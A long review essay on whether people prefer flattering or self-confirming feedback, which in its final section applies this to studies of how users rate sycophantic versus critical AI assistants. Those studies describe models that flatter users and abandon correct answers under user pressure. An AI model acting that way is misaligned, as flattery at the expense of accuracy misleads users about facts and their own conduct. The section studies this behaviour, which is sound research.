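The first two results are clear. Only the last tests the motives against each other, and it was a split of 16 students to 10. If the students had chosen by coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Their average strength of preference points the same way and is somewhat stronger evidence, but it also fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

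Swann and colleagues doubt that people with low self-esteem can follow this strategy. Some qualities, such as likability, come up in almost any relationship, and friends who notice one serious fault tend to think less of the whole person. Someone with many negative self-views may have to choose between people who admire her in general and people who don't. Most participants in these studies named sports or the arts as their worst subject, and most people can avoid discussing either for years.

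### Choosing feedback and rating how much one wants it

In their meta-analysis, Kwang and Swann also found that the results depended on how people were asked. When people chose which feedback to see, consistency had the larger effect (0.32, against 0.18 for favourability). When they rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, favourability had the larger effect (0.41, against 0.27 for consistency). One could read this as another conflict between feeling and thinking, in which a rating lets people express a wish, while a choice commits them and so makes them think harder.

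The evidence for that reading is weaker than it seems. The 0.18 appears to be a mistake, because the six choice studies in the published table average 0.11. Correcting it sharpens the contrast, but one rating study, by Silvera and Seger, has a favourability effect of 0.90. Without that study, the ratings give 0.33 for favourability and 0.28 for consistency, a small difference.

The categories are also untidy. Kwang and Swann class the first two 1989 studies as ratings, though the women in the first picked two questions out of six, and the second used similar measures. Kwang and Swann enter a favourability effect of zero for both. In the first study, that is about right for the choice of questions within a topic, because the women's lean towards good news about their strengths cancels their lean towards bad news about their weaknesses. But it leaves out their strong preference for hearing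 about their strengths.

Sorting the studies by who ran them reveals a bigger problem. The averages below come from the published table, and larger studies again count for more.

| Measure | Researchers | Participants | Favourability effect | Consistency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing feedback | Swann and co-authors | 371 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Choosing feedback | Others | 120 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
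| Rating feedback | Swann and co-authors | 82 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Rating feedback | Others | 470 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Within the same research group, the favourability effect is almost the same whether people chose or rated. Swann and his co-authors found practically no effect with either method, and other researchers found a large one with both. The choice and rating studies differ overall because Swann's group ran five of the six choice studies, while other groups supplied most of the participants in the rating studies. Only one choice study came from outside Swann's group, so these results can't rule out a real difference between choosing and rating, but the published averages no longer give much reason to believe in one.

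The research groups' results may differ because of whom they recruited, rather than because anyone was biased. Swann's group often recruits people with clearly negative self-views, who are scarce in unselected samples. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996), one of the choice studies, included clinically depressed people as well as others with low self-esteem, and found an overall lean towards unfavourable feedback (−0.21). Self-verification theory predicts this result if most of the participants thought badly of themselves. Asking the same people to choose between two evaluations and also to rate them, in random order, would remove most of these doubts.

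Choosing a person may also differ from choosing something to read. In the five studies where people chose an evaluator to meet, both effects were small, at 0.13 for favourability and 0.17 for consistency. In two other studies, people rated how much they wanted to meet each evaluator. The favourability effect was zero and the consistency effect was 0.38, the opposite of what we would expect if ratings brought out the wish for praise. Kwang and Swann left these two studies out of their final averages because the studies had measured only negative self-views.

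### When the critic may also reject you

An evaluator, unlike a written report, might dislike the person choosing. Two experiments that Rudich and Vallacher published in 1999 suggest that this possibility strongly affects the choice. In the first, with 47 participants, choices between evaluators showed a consistency effect of 0.36 and almost no favourability effect (0.06). In the second, the 50 participants had reason to think that the unfavourable evaluator was likely to reject them. The favourability effect rose to 0.60 and the consistency effect fell to −0.62.

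The two effects add up to about zero, so people with positive self-views hardly cared which evaluator they met. Almost all of the avoidance of the critic came from people with negative self-views, as the strong version of self-enhancement theory would predict.

Accuracy ratings in the second experiment still showed a consistency effect of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for favourability, so people with negative self-views found the criticism at least as accurate as the praise. They seem to have chosen the favourable evaluator even though they believed the critical one.

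Kwang and Swann excluded the second experiment from their final averages, reasoning that an evaluator who breaks off contact can't keep confirming anyone's self-view. They think the choices show that people want to belong and will give up confirmation to avoid being left out. They also cite evidence that people with low self-esteem hesitate to enter new social situations unless they are almost certain they will be accepted.

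That is plausible, and it means that choosing an admirer isn't always a sign of wanting admiration. But it also means that many everyday choices wouldn't count against self-verification theory, because people who criticise someone's character often do want less to do with them. If Dana suspects that lunch with her critic will be their last, she will probably go with the classmate who called her charming, though she may still think the critic was right.

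## Blood pressure, facial expression and changed self-views

Most of the evidence for Shrauger's split comes from asking people how they feel and what they think of the feedback, and their answers may be misleading. Dana might say the criticism upset her even if it didn't, because she assumes that criticism upsets people. She might also call it accurate without changing how she sees herself. Some researchers have therefore recorded people's physical reactions, or compared their self-views before and after feedback.

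### A job interview with scripted reactions

Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) objected in *Consistency Over Flattery* that the evidence on feelings came only from self-reports. They put 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard through a mock job interview. Each student first filled in a questionnaire on general self-esteem and rested while a monitor recorded their blood pressure. The students then prepared a five-minute speech for two interviewers.

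The interviewers followed a script. With a random half of the students, they began to smile and nod 30 seconds into the speech. A minute later they interrupted with praise, such as telling the student that he or she was very clear. With the other half they frowned and shook their heads, then said, for example, that the student could be much clearer and more articulate. They kept smiling or frowning during the five minutes of questions that followed.

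The students rated their feelings before the speech and again before the questions. The researchers measured how much each student's blood pressure rose between the rest period and the questions. At Berkeley, two coders watched silent video of the speech after the interruption and judged how negative each student's face and posture looked. At Harvard, the students made a collage after the interview, and six professional artists rated its creativity.

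The table shows the effect of feedback on each measure, in standard deviations. Criticism is coded as −1 and praise as +1, so the gap between them is twice the number shown. A minus sign means a less negative reaction after praise in the first three rows and a less creative collage after praise in the last row. "Low" and "high" self-esteem mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

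| Measure | Students | Effect of feedback | Interaction with self-esteem | Effect at low self-esteem | Effect at high self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported negative mood | 147 | −0.34 | 0.01 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| Rise in blood pressure | 115 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| Negative expression | 75 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.59 |
| Creativity of collage | 68 | −0.10 | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0.18 |

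Reported mood depended only on favourability, as in the 1987 speech experiment, but the estimate was more precise than in 1987. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.05, so any effect of consistency on reported mood was probably at most a quarter the size of the favourability effect.

Results on the other three measures depended on self-esteem. After criticism, students with higher self-esteem had a larger rise in blood pressure and looked more unhappy. Students with low self-esteem clearly showed the reverse, a better reaction to criticism than to praise, only in their collages. For blood pressure, the reversal did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance. Facial expression showed no reversal, as these students also looked slightly less negative after praise. Ayduk and colleagues are therefore only partly right that students with negative self-views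 showed the opposite pattern to confident students.

Few of these students can have thought badly of themselves. On a scale from 1 to 6, self-esteem averaged 5.21 at Berkeley and 4.77 at Harvard. Even a student one standard deviation below the average scored about 4, above the midpoint of 3.5. This may be why the reversals were weak, but it also means criticism did not closely match most "low" students' self-views.

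The samples were small, so the results are imprecise. Rough 95 per cent intervals for the interaction all come close to zero, running from −0.42 to −0.04 for blood pressure, from −0.44 to −0.02 for expression and from 0.03 to 0.53 for creativity. The blood pressure result was similar in size at both universities but not statistically reliable at either alone, and it was weaker during the speech. The expression and creativity results each come from a single university.

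### What the body may be recording

Ayduk and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between reported mood and the other measures. People may report the feeling they think they should have, such as happiness after success. Or they may be unaware of some of their reactions.

Either could be true, but people do sometimes report that criticism hurts less when it fits, as the adolescents in van Houtum and colleagues' study did. *Vicarious praise and pain* reports a similar result among 60 parents who read words about their adolescent child. Negative words worsened the parents' mood, especially when they thought the words did not apply. This shows that a consistency effect on mood need not come from a wish to confirm one's view of oneself, because the criticism was about someone else.

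In the interview study, students with lower self-esteem reported feeling worse even before anyone had praised or criticised them, so the students did not hide bad moods in general. The students might still have shared an assumption about how criticism ought to feel.

A third possibility is that blood pressure and facial expression partly reflect what people think. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that neither is a pure measure of affect. Blood pressure responds to how people judge a situation as well as how they feel about it, and a student may smile less because they doubt the interviewers' praise. If so, the results are compatible with Shrauger's proposal, because consistency would affect these measures through belief.

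Effort could also explain the blood pressure result. A confident student who thinks the interviewers have misjudged her may have more reason to try hard during the questions than a student who agrees with them. At Berkeley, larger rises in blood pressure went with larger increases in two markers of inflammation (correlations of 0.37 and 0.35). The researchers take this as a sign that the rises were harmful, but the combination of feedback and self-esteem did not reliably affect either marker.

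Blood pressure and facial expression correlated at only 0.17, though they were measured during different parts of the interview. If both reflected a feeling that students missed or concealed, the correlation should have been fairly high. Blood pressure was almost unrelated to reported mood (0.04 at Berkeley and −0.11 at Harvard), and expression was modestly related to it (0.24).

The timing of the measures does not really support Ayduk and colleagues' view that self-verification can influence people quickly. They think their results contradict the idea that checking feedback against the self-view is slow, but the coders judged expression over the three and a half minutes after the interruption, and the blood pressure readings came later still. In Hixon and Swann's experiments, 45 seconds was enough for self-views to affect people's answers.

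The collages are an even less direct measure of feeling. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that reconciling feedback with a self-view it contradicts takes effort, leaving people with less for the next task. Inconsistent feedback could therefore worsen performance on that task even if it caused no distress. Mood seems an unlikely explanation, since reported mood was almost unrelated to creativity (−0.04).

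The general objection is still good, because a mood questionnaire measures only feelings that people notice and are willing to report. Shrauger's claim about affect is therefore well supported for reported feelings but unsettled for unreported ones.

### Asking for the self-view twice

Accuracy ratings have a similar weakness. Dana could call a compliment accurate to be polite and go on declining invitations. If she believes it, her opinion of herself should change, which researchers can test by asking how she sees herself before and after the feedback.

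In *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* (García‐Arch, Sabio‐Albert and Fuentemilla, 2025), Spanish students recorded descriptions of their own personalities and believed that three other participants had listened and rated them. The students first said yes or no to whether adjectives such as "friendly" described them. They then gave themselves a numerical rating on each trait and saw the listeners' supposed average, which a computer had generated. After going through all the traits, they rated themselves again.

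The researchers counted feedback as consistent if it went further than a student's own rating in the direction of their yes-or-no answer. Suppose Dana says she isn't sociable and rates herself 30 out of 100. A rating of 20 from the listeners would be unfavourable and consistent, while a rating of 40 would be favourable and inconsistent.

In the first experiment, students' self-views moved towards favourable feedback and slightly away from unfavourable feedback. But most students described themselves positively, so favourable feedback was usually also consistent with their self-views. The odds of being consistent were 11 times higher for favourable feedback than for unfavourable. Kwang and Swann raised this problem about studies that ignore self-views, and here it arises across each person's traits.

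In the third experiment, the researchers selected equal numbers of positive and negative self-views from each of 45 students. Nearly everyone has both, so they did not need to find people with low self-esteem. They also kept the feedback within 15 points of the student's own rating. The table gives the estimated change on a 100-point scale. Positive numbers mean movement towards the feedback, and negative numbers mean movement away.

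| Feedback | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Unfavourable | 2.5 | −3.9 |

The consistency effect was 6.4 points and the favourability effect 3.6. In the researchers' main analysis, consistency accounted for 28 per cent of the variation not explained by other factors, and favourability for 10 per cent. Both effects lasted until the next day. Changes in self-view depended on both, but more on consistency, as did the cognitive reactions in the 2010 meta-analysis. On these estimates, a low rating would make Dana surer that she is unsociable, and a higher one would hardly affect her.

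Moving away from unfavourable, inconsistent feedback looks more like self-protection than ordinary reasoning, because someone who merely doubts the evidence should keep the same self-rating. However, the table's figures are adjusted for how much room students had to move on the scale. A student who rates herself 75 can move up 25 points or down 74. The model adds 0.21 points of expected movement for every point of room, so expected movement differs by about 10 points between the two directions, which is more than the whole consistency effect.

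Some adjustment is sensible, because second ratings tend to drift towards the middle of a scale whatever people hear in between. But the result depends heavily on making the right adjustment. If the students' first ratings were typically above about 66 or below about 35, their unadjusted ratings would have moved further towards inconsistent feedback than towards consistent feedback. The movement away from criticism might also disappear. A group that rated themselves twice without feedback would show how much drift to subtract.

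In a fourth experiment, 40 students did the same task about a stranger after hearing a seven-minute recording. This is close to comparing Dana's view of herself with her view of her cousin, which could help separate a motive from ordinary reasoning. The students accepted inconsistent feedback about the stranger more readily than the earlier group had accepted it about themselves, and favourable feedback now changed their opinions even when it was inconsistent. But an opinion formed in seven minutes is weaker than one formed over a lifetime, so ordinary reasoning would also make it easier to change.

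### Larger changes after bad results

Brotzeller's (2026) dissertation, *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback*, reports the opposite result on favourability. It brings together nine studies, including four published in 2024 that found larger changes in self-concept after negative feedback.

In one of the four, 373 people rated their ability to picture and rotate objects in their minds. They then took one or three short tests and received false scores about 5 or 20 percentage points above or below their estimate. On a nine-point scale, their self-ratings changed by about 0.9 points after bad scores and 0.6 after good ones. Whether the score was good or bad explained about 5 per cent of the variation in how much the ratings changed.

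Two more studies used people's real scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. People again changed their self-views more when they scored below their own estimates, by about 0.3 points in one study (373 people) and 0.8 points in the other (453 people). In the remaining study, people recalled feedback from their own lives, and those who recalled negative feedback were more inclined to reconsider their self-view.

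Brotzeller suspected that people learn more from bad results when they think they can improve. The second emotion study tested this by telling half the participants that training improves the skill and the other half that it hardly helps. Bad scores had a larger effect than good ones in both groups, by about the same amount. She also suggests that people may treat negative information as more informative because it is rarer and more surprising than positive information.

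A follow-up published in 2025 found the same difference in a new experiment with 1,149 people. They worked on ten reasoning problems, such as predicting which way a set of gears would turn, and learned whether each answer was right. Some then spent a few minutes reflecting in writing on their performance and ability, while others memorised lists of words. Self-ratings changed by 0.76 points on a six-point scale among those who reflected and by 0.64 among those who memorised words. Reflection had about the same effect after good and bad results. If people had used the time mainly to defend their existing self-views, reflection should have reduced the change.

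Revised self-ratings are also self-reports, and someone who answers the same question twice may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. Brotzeller tested whether this expectation affects the ratings in two experiments with 957 people. In the first, participants changed their ratings by an average of 14.1 points on a 100-point scale when told that the researchers expected a change, 15.5 when told that they expected none, and 16.6 when told nothing about it. These differences were not reliable. However, two-thirds of the people told that no change was expected still thought the researchers expected one, which weakens the test. The second experiment used clearer instructions and again found almost no difference. People therefore don't seem to revise their self-ratings just to please researchers.

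### Why the directions differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored change. García-Arch and colleagues gave negative scores to movement away from the feedback. Brotzeller measured the size of any change, in either direction, so a person who reacted to criticism by thinking better of herself would count as having changed a lot.

The scoring rule clearly affects the answer. If we ignore the minus signs in the table from the third Spanish experiment, favourable feedback produces an average change of (6.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 3.2 points and unfavourable feedback produces (2.5 + 3.9) / 2 = 3.2, so the advantage of favourable feedback disappears. The tie is exact only because the model assumes that the two effects add together, and averages are a rough substitute for individual scores.

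It doesn't explain why Brotzeller found larger changes after bad scores, but the tests themselves might. In the study with false scores, participants had two minutes for 18 to 20 difficult problems, and many may have concluded that they were worse at such problems than they had thought. This would add to the effect of a bad score and reduce the effect of a good one. Average self-ratings fell from 5.65 to 5.34, even though about half the participants had received good scores. A bias towards negative feedback would also produce this fall, so separating the two explanations would require a group that took the tests but received no score.

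The scores also seem not to have been the only source of change. People whose scores were 5 percentage points from their own estimates, or about 0.4 points on the nine-point scale, changed their self-ratings by nearly 0.6 points on average. Some of that change must be random variation between two answers to the same questions, or a reaction to something other than the score.

The kind of feedback differed too. A student can easily dismiss the opinion of three strangers who have heard one recording, but a percentage of correct answers is harder to dispute. But test scores don't always produce larger changes after bad news. Stake's students revised their estimates about equally in both directions.

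Brotzeller's studies mainly provide evidence about favourability, because they did not separate feedback that confirmed a positive or negative self-view from feedback that contradicted it. People changed their self-views more when their scores were further from their own estimates. This limits how strongly they can be protecting those views, at least for abilities such as rotating shapes, which are central to few people's lives.

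### Paying to revisit a score that seems wrong

People may not want to avoid feedback that contradicts their self-views, even if they doubt it. A 2025 preprint, *Robust preferences for information that violates one’s self-perception*, tested this with money. In its first experiment, 58 Israeli psychology students rated themselves on various traits and returned a week later to fill in a short questionnaire on each. They then saw false scores that either matched their own ratings or differed by about 30 points.

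The students rated each questionnaire's accuracy from 0 to 100. They also said how much they wanted to retake or avoid it, and gave up part of a small cash bonus if they had a preference.

The students' accuracy ratings depended strongly on whether the scores matched their self-ratings. Matching scores averaged 89.8 for accuracy on traits where students rated themselves highly and 78.6 on traits where they rated themselves as middling. Scores above their self-ratings averaged 45.6, and scores below them averaged 30.5. A second experiment with 59 students included negative traits such as selfishness. Matching scores averaged about 93 for both positive and negative traits, so the students accepted unflattering matches as readily as flattering ones. The students had seen their own rating just before each score, which made a mismatch easy to notice.

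But students paid to retake the questionnaires whose scores had differed from their self-ratings and to avoid those whose scores had matched. In the first experiment, they gave up the most money to retake questionnaires that had scored them lower than they rated themselves. Neither self-enhancement nor self-verification straightforwardly predicts this, unless students hoped to correct the scores by answering again. The preprint's main explanation is curiosity, since students would learn little from a score that matched their own rating.

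In a third experiment, fifty students had no chance to correct anything. They chose between seeing their own rating of a trait again and seeing a score from an algorithm they believed was validated. When both options paid the same, they chose the algorithm's score 620 times out of 695. This is weak evidence that people prefer contradiction to confirmation, because the alternative was a number they had supplied themselves. A better comparison would offer them two new evaluations, one likely to match their own rating and one likely to differ from it.

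## How people rate agreeable and critical AI assistants

When someone tells an AI assistant about a quarrel with a friend, the assistant usually gives feedback, and may say that the person behaved well or badly. The person may enjoy the reply but not believe it, or the reverse. Researchers have recently asked people to rate such replies in studies of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. If Shrauger's proposal extends to these ratings, agreeable assistants should get higher ratings than critical ones on questions about feelings, while answers to questions about belief should depend on what users already think.

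### The experiments and their questions

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model that differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The accuracy-first version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. A "soft" sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and a "hard" version never told users they were wrong. The default version had no special instructions.

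In one study, 200 people in the United States each discussed three policy proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. In the other, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had drafted.

Naveed and Fain also tested the versions without participants, on factual questions where a user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the default version 59.6 per cent, the soft version 44.7 per cent and the hard version 8.7 per cent. Without such pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a general knowledge test, so the gap came from how often they gave way rather than from differences in knowledge.

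Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

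*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one study, 391 people had one conversation about a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. A three-week study followed 1,364 people, most of whom had up to 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. In another, 500 people tried all three kinds and chose one to keep talking to.

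Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". They collected 1,003 usable questionnaires from people who read about conflicts at work or in private life and an AI reply to each.

The table sorts the main ratings from these studies into affective, cognitive and mixed. A rating is mixed if an honest answer could draw on both feeling and belief. The researchers did not sort their questions this way, and some placements are debatable.

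| Rating | Type | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | Affective | Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first version 0.47 to 0.64 points below the others (five-point scale) |
| Emotional support | Affective | Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations above neutral |
| Esteem support | Affective | Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic assistant 0.73 standard deviations above neutral |
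| Respect for the user's viewpoint | Mixed | Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first version 0.71 to 0.81 points below the others |
| Certainty about what to do | Mixed | Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic assistant 0.39 standard deviations above neutral |
| Quality of the response | Mixed | Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic replies 9 to 15% above critical ones |
| Moral trust | Mixed | Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic replies 6 to 9% above critical ones |
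| Warmth | Mixed | Yu and Rau | Usually highest for affirmative replies |
| Trust in the information and reasoning | Cognitive | Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first version 0.52 points below default |
| Performance trust | Cognitive | Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic replies 6 to 8% above critical ones |
| Informational support | Cognitive | Ibrahim and colleagues | No reliable difference (0.07 standard deviations) |
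| Competence | Cognitive | Yu and Rau | Highest for neutral or affirmative replies |

None of these ratings directly measures whether people thought the assistant's statements were accurate, which was the main cognitive question in the research on self-views. The closest of the seven conversation ratings in Naveed and Fain's questionnaire was "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM." They also asked whether the assistant considered several perspectives fairly and whether its arguments were persuasive, but they report results only for respect, satisfaction and trust. They report no ratings of the assistant from the email study.

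### Feeling supported and getting useful information

The single-conversation study shows the clearest split of the kind Shrauger described. People felt much more cared for and valued by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one, but they rated the two about equally for informational support. With 391 people, the 0.07 difference in informational support has a margin of error of about 0.2, so either assistant could have a small advantage, but not one as large as the sycophantic assistant's advantage in esteem support.

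The comparison was with a neutral assistant, so dislike of criticism alone can't explain the result. However, informational support meant practical advice and new perspectives, and someone can find a suggestion useful without judging any claim to be true. The neutral assistant was also instructed to present multiple perspectives, so one might have expected it to score higher. A tie could mean that people judged the information separately from their feelings, or that pleasant feelings made up for a narrower range of ideas.

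The three-week study suggests that feelings affect some judgements of usefulness. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations, felt more understood, and found the conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral one. They were not reliably more certain of their views, although certainty had differed after the single conversations. "Helpful" is a broad word, since a conversation can help someone by cheering them up even if it contains no good advice.

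"Feeling understood" is also hard to classify. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as part of a relationship, much like feeling cared for, but Seih and colleagues had used almost the same phrase as a measure of accuracy. A user may feel understood because an assistant was kind or because it described her situation correctly, and the rating doesn't show which.

When people chose between three assistants, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another assistant to say they picked theirs because it understood them best. People who picked the challenging assistant more often cited objective advice as a reason. The share who mentioned useful advice did not differ reliably between the groups.

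These reasons are consistent with a division between feeling and belief, but they don't show a crossfire in any one person, because each participant explained only their own choice. Someone who picked the sycophantic assistant may have thought the challenging one was more objective and still wanted to avoid it, or may have thought the sycophantic one was better in every way. Asking all 500 people which assistant was the most objective would have distinguished these cases.

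Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried to change people's judgement of an assistant without changing its replies. They had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with the same sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Ratings of how much the chatbot made people feel understood, validated and cared for did not change reliably.

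This fits Shrauger's proposal, because information about the chatbot's bias should affect what people think of its replies more than how the replies feel. But the effects are small. Feeling understood and cared for changed by at most 0.07 standard deviations, which is not clearly different from the 0.11 for objectivity. The contrast with moral trust is somewhat stronger.

The warning also did not reliably make people less convinced that they had behaved well in the conflict. So people can think less of a source and still hold the conclusion it supports. Some may have believed they were right before they opened the chat, in which case discounting the chatbot's support would not change their view.

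### Judging whether an assistant is objective

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that, in political conversations, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. They may have wanted confirmation, or they may have used the same ordinary reasoning that made Dana doubt the classmate who praised her.

The same experiments found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, while the one-sided presentation of facts changed how extreme and certain their attitudes were. This distinction is useful for the crossfire because one reply can contain both validation and one-sided facts, and each can affect a different reaction.

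There is less evidence from personal conflicts. In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues measured how objective people thought the adviser was, but in the main report they give only one result from this measure, that sycophantic replies influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people spontaneously described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7 per cent of reflections on the sycophantic chatbot and 8 per cent of those on the critical one.

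Those figures show that some people see flattery as impartial advice, but they are a poor measure of what everyone thought, because more than nine in ten people did not mention objectivity and many of them might have had an opinion if asked.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on a sycophancy scale than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Yu and Rau's participants also gave steadily higher sycophancy ratings as replies became more validating.

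Recognising excessive praise did lower people's opinion of the assistant in Yu and Rau's study. Competence ratings, which combined "competent", "credible" and "knowledgeable", were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell when the praise became stronger. Warmth ratings usually fell too, except in personal relationship conflicts, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again than the sycophantic ones. Yu and Rau suggest that people in an emotional conflict may take even extravagant support as a sign of care.

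Participants noticed the flattery, but it only modestly lowered their trust in the assistant and their ratings of its competence. A rough conversion of the published F values suggests that, after allowing for the other factors, the level of validation explained about 25 per cent of the variation in perceived sycophancy, 6 per cent in warmth, 3 per cent in trust and 2 per cent in competence.

The study's setup may also have made the flattery easier to notice. Judging from the statistics, each person gave about ten ratings, so participants could compare effusive replies with restrained ones. They were also reading about other people's conflicts, and praise meant for somebody else may be easier to see through. In Naveed and Fain's study, each person discussed their own opinions with only one version of the assistant, and the sycophantic versions' scores did not differ reliably from the default's.

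When users stated an opinion in Naveed and Fain's tests, even the default version gave the matching answer between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, where an even split would be 50 per cent. Its users may already have had about as much agreement as they wanted. Cheng and colleagues compared only two kinds of reply, critical and agreeable. If ratings rise and then fall as agreement increases, a comparison of two points could easily miss the fall.

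People can rate a more critical assistant higher on practical tasks. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices rated a less sycophantic chatbot higher than a more sycophantic one for its alternative ideas, how much they thought they had improved and how engaged they felt. Engagement is partly a feeling, so people don't always give an agreeable assistant higher affective ratings. A person stuck on a technical problem has a reason to welcome a correction, which probably reflects less on them than criticism of how they treated a friend.

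Many of the novices noticed that the two chatbots behaved differently but thought the way they had worded their prompts was the cause. One said that the less sycophantic chatbot warned about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas". People who blame their own prompts for an assistant's flattery may notice it without rating the assistant lower.

### Why trust does not split neatly

If trust means confidence that someone is right, it should be a cognitive reaction. An accurate assistant that disagrees with people might then lose on satisfaction but should lose less on trust. Naveed and Fain's results slightly support this. The accuracy-first version scored below the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. It also scored reliably below the two sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction, but not on trust. However, the margins of error for these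 gaps overlap heavily, and Naveed and Fain did not test whether the gaps differ from one another.

Users of the critical assistant had little chance to see that it was more accurate, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions under pressure, while participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the results therefore don't show that people knowingly prefer a less accurate answer.

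Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised trust and general approval by almost the same amount. In the live conversations, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality, 0.43 for performance trust and 0.45 for moral trust. They were also more willing to use it again, by 0.61 points. This rating resembles attraction to the evaluator, which was a mixed measure in the speech experiment.

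The items in the trust scales help explain why trust ratings move with approval. Performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the assistant is. Moral trust covers whether it is truthful and has integrity, but also whether it is considerate and has goodwill. A user might rate a flattering assistant as considerate but not truthful, and the average would hide the difference. Publishing the results for each word would be an easy way to look for a crossfire in existing data.

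People may also have had good reason to distrust the critical chatbot. In the live study, it had instructions to treat people's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever they described. Yet Cheng and colleagues had chosen kinds of conflict in which either side could have a reasonable argument. An adviser that always sides against the user is no more reliable than one that always sides with them, so the difference in trust doesn't show that people mistook flattery for accuracy.

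*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) found that people's trust in a chatbot can differ from their opinion of its arguments. Average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave a balanced view, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Yet people who talked to the opposing chatbot tended to praise its logical arguments. They also complained that it was rigid and inconsistent, which is a sensible reason to trust it less. The low score therefore seems to reflect doubts about the chatbot despite respect for its individual arguments.

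Yu and Rau measured trust by asking people whether the assistant was trustworthy, honest and reliable. Moderate support increased trust and excessive support reduced it, the same pattern as for competence. Trust thus resembles approval when supportive assistants are compared with critical ones, but is more like a judgement of reliability when people can see that the support is excessive.

### Separating agreement from tone

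People may rate an assistant lower for its tone rather than for disagreeing with them. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first version to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, and their sycophantic versions to be warm. This difference could explain the entire gap in respect, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. Yu and Rau's replies had the same problem by design, since the tone moved from corrective to effusive as the validation increased.

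In the studies of support and choice, Ibrahim and colleagues gave their assistants the same instructions about tone, but then removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies in a second step. This made the replies more neutral in content and may also have made them sound colder.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement by writing each sycophantic and critical reply in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. They randomly assigned the replies to 804 people. Style had no reliable effect on ratings of quality or performance trust, while agreement raised both. Tone alone therefore can't explain why people rated the sycophantic replies more highly.

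For moral trust, by contrast, the effect of agreement seemed to depend on the tone of the reply. If the researchers coded the styles in the usual way, agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like, but by only about 0.04 points (0.61 − 0.57) when it was warm. People may therefore see a warm assistant that disagrees with them as almost as well-meaning as one that agrees. The estimate is imprecise, and the interaction between agreement and warmth only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that considerate wording could reduce the loss of moral trust from disagreeing.

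Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Their figures therefore combine any rise in ratings from agreement with any drop from criticism. If some people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also took the neutral assistant to be on their side, that study may have underestimated the effect of agreement.

### Praise that users do not believe

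Suppose Dana tells an assistant that she was rude to a friend. If it replies that she was rude, it agrees with her but criticises her, whereas if it replies that she was only being honest, it contradicts her but flatters her. People call both agreement and flattery sycophantic. Tests of agreement with a user's stated views, such as Naveed and Fain's, would count the critical reply as agreement. Cheng and colleagues study whether an assistant affirms the user, and they point out that it can do so by rejecting the user's admission of fault.

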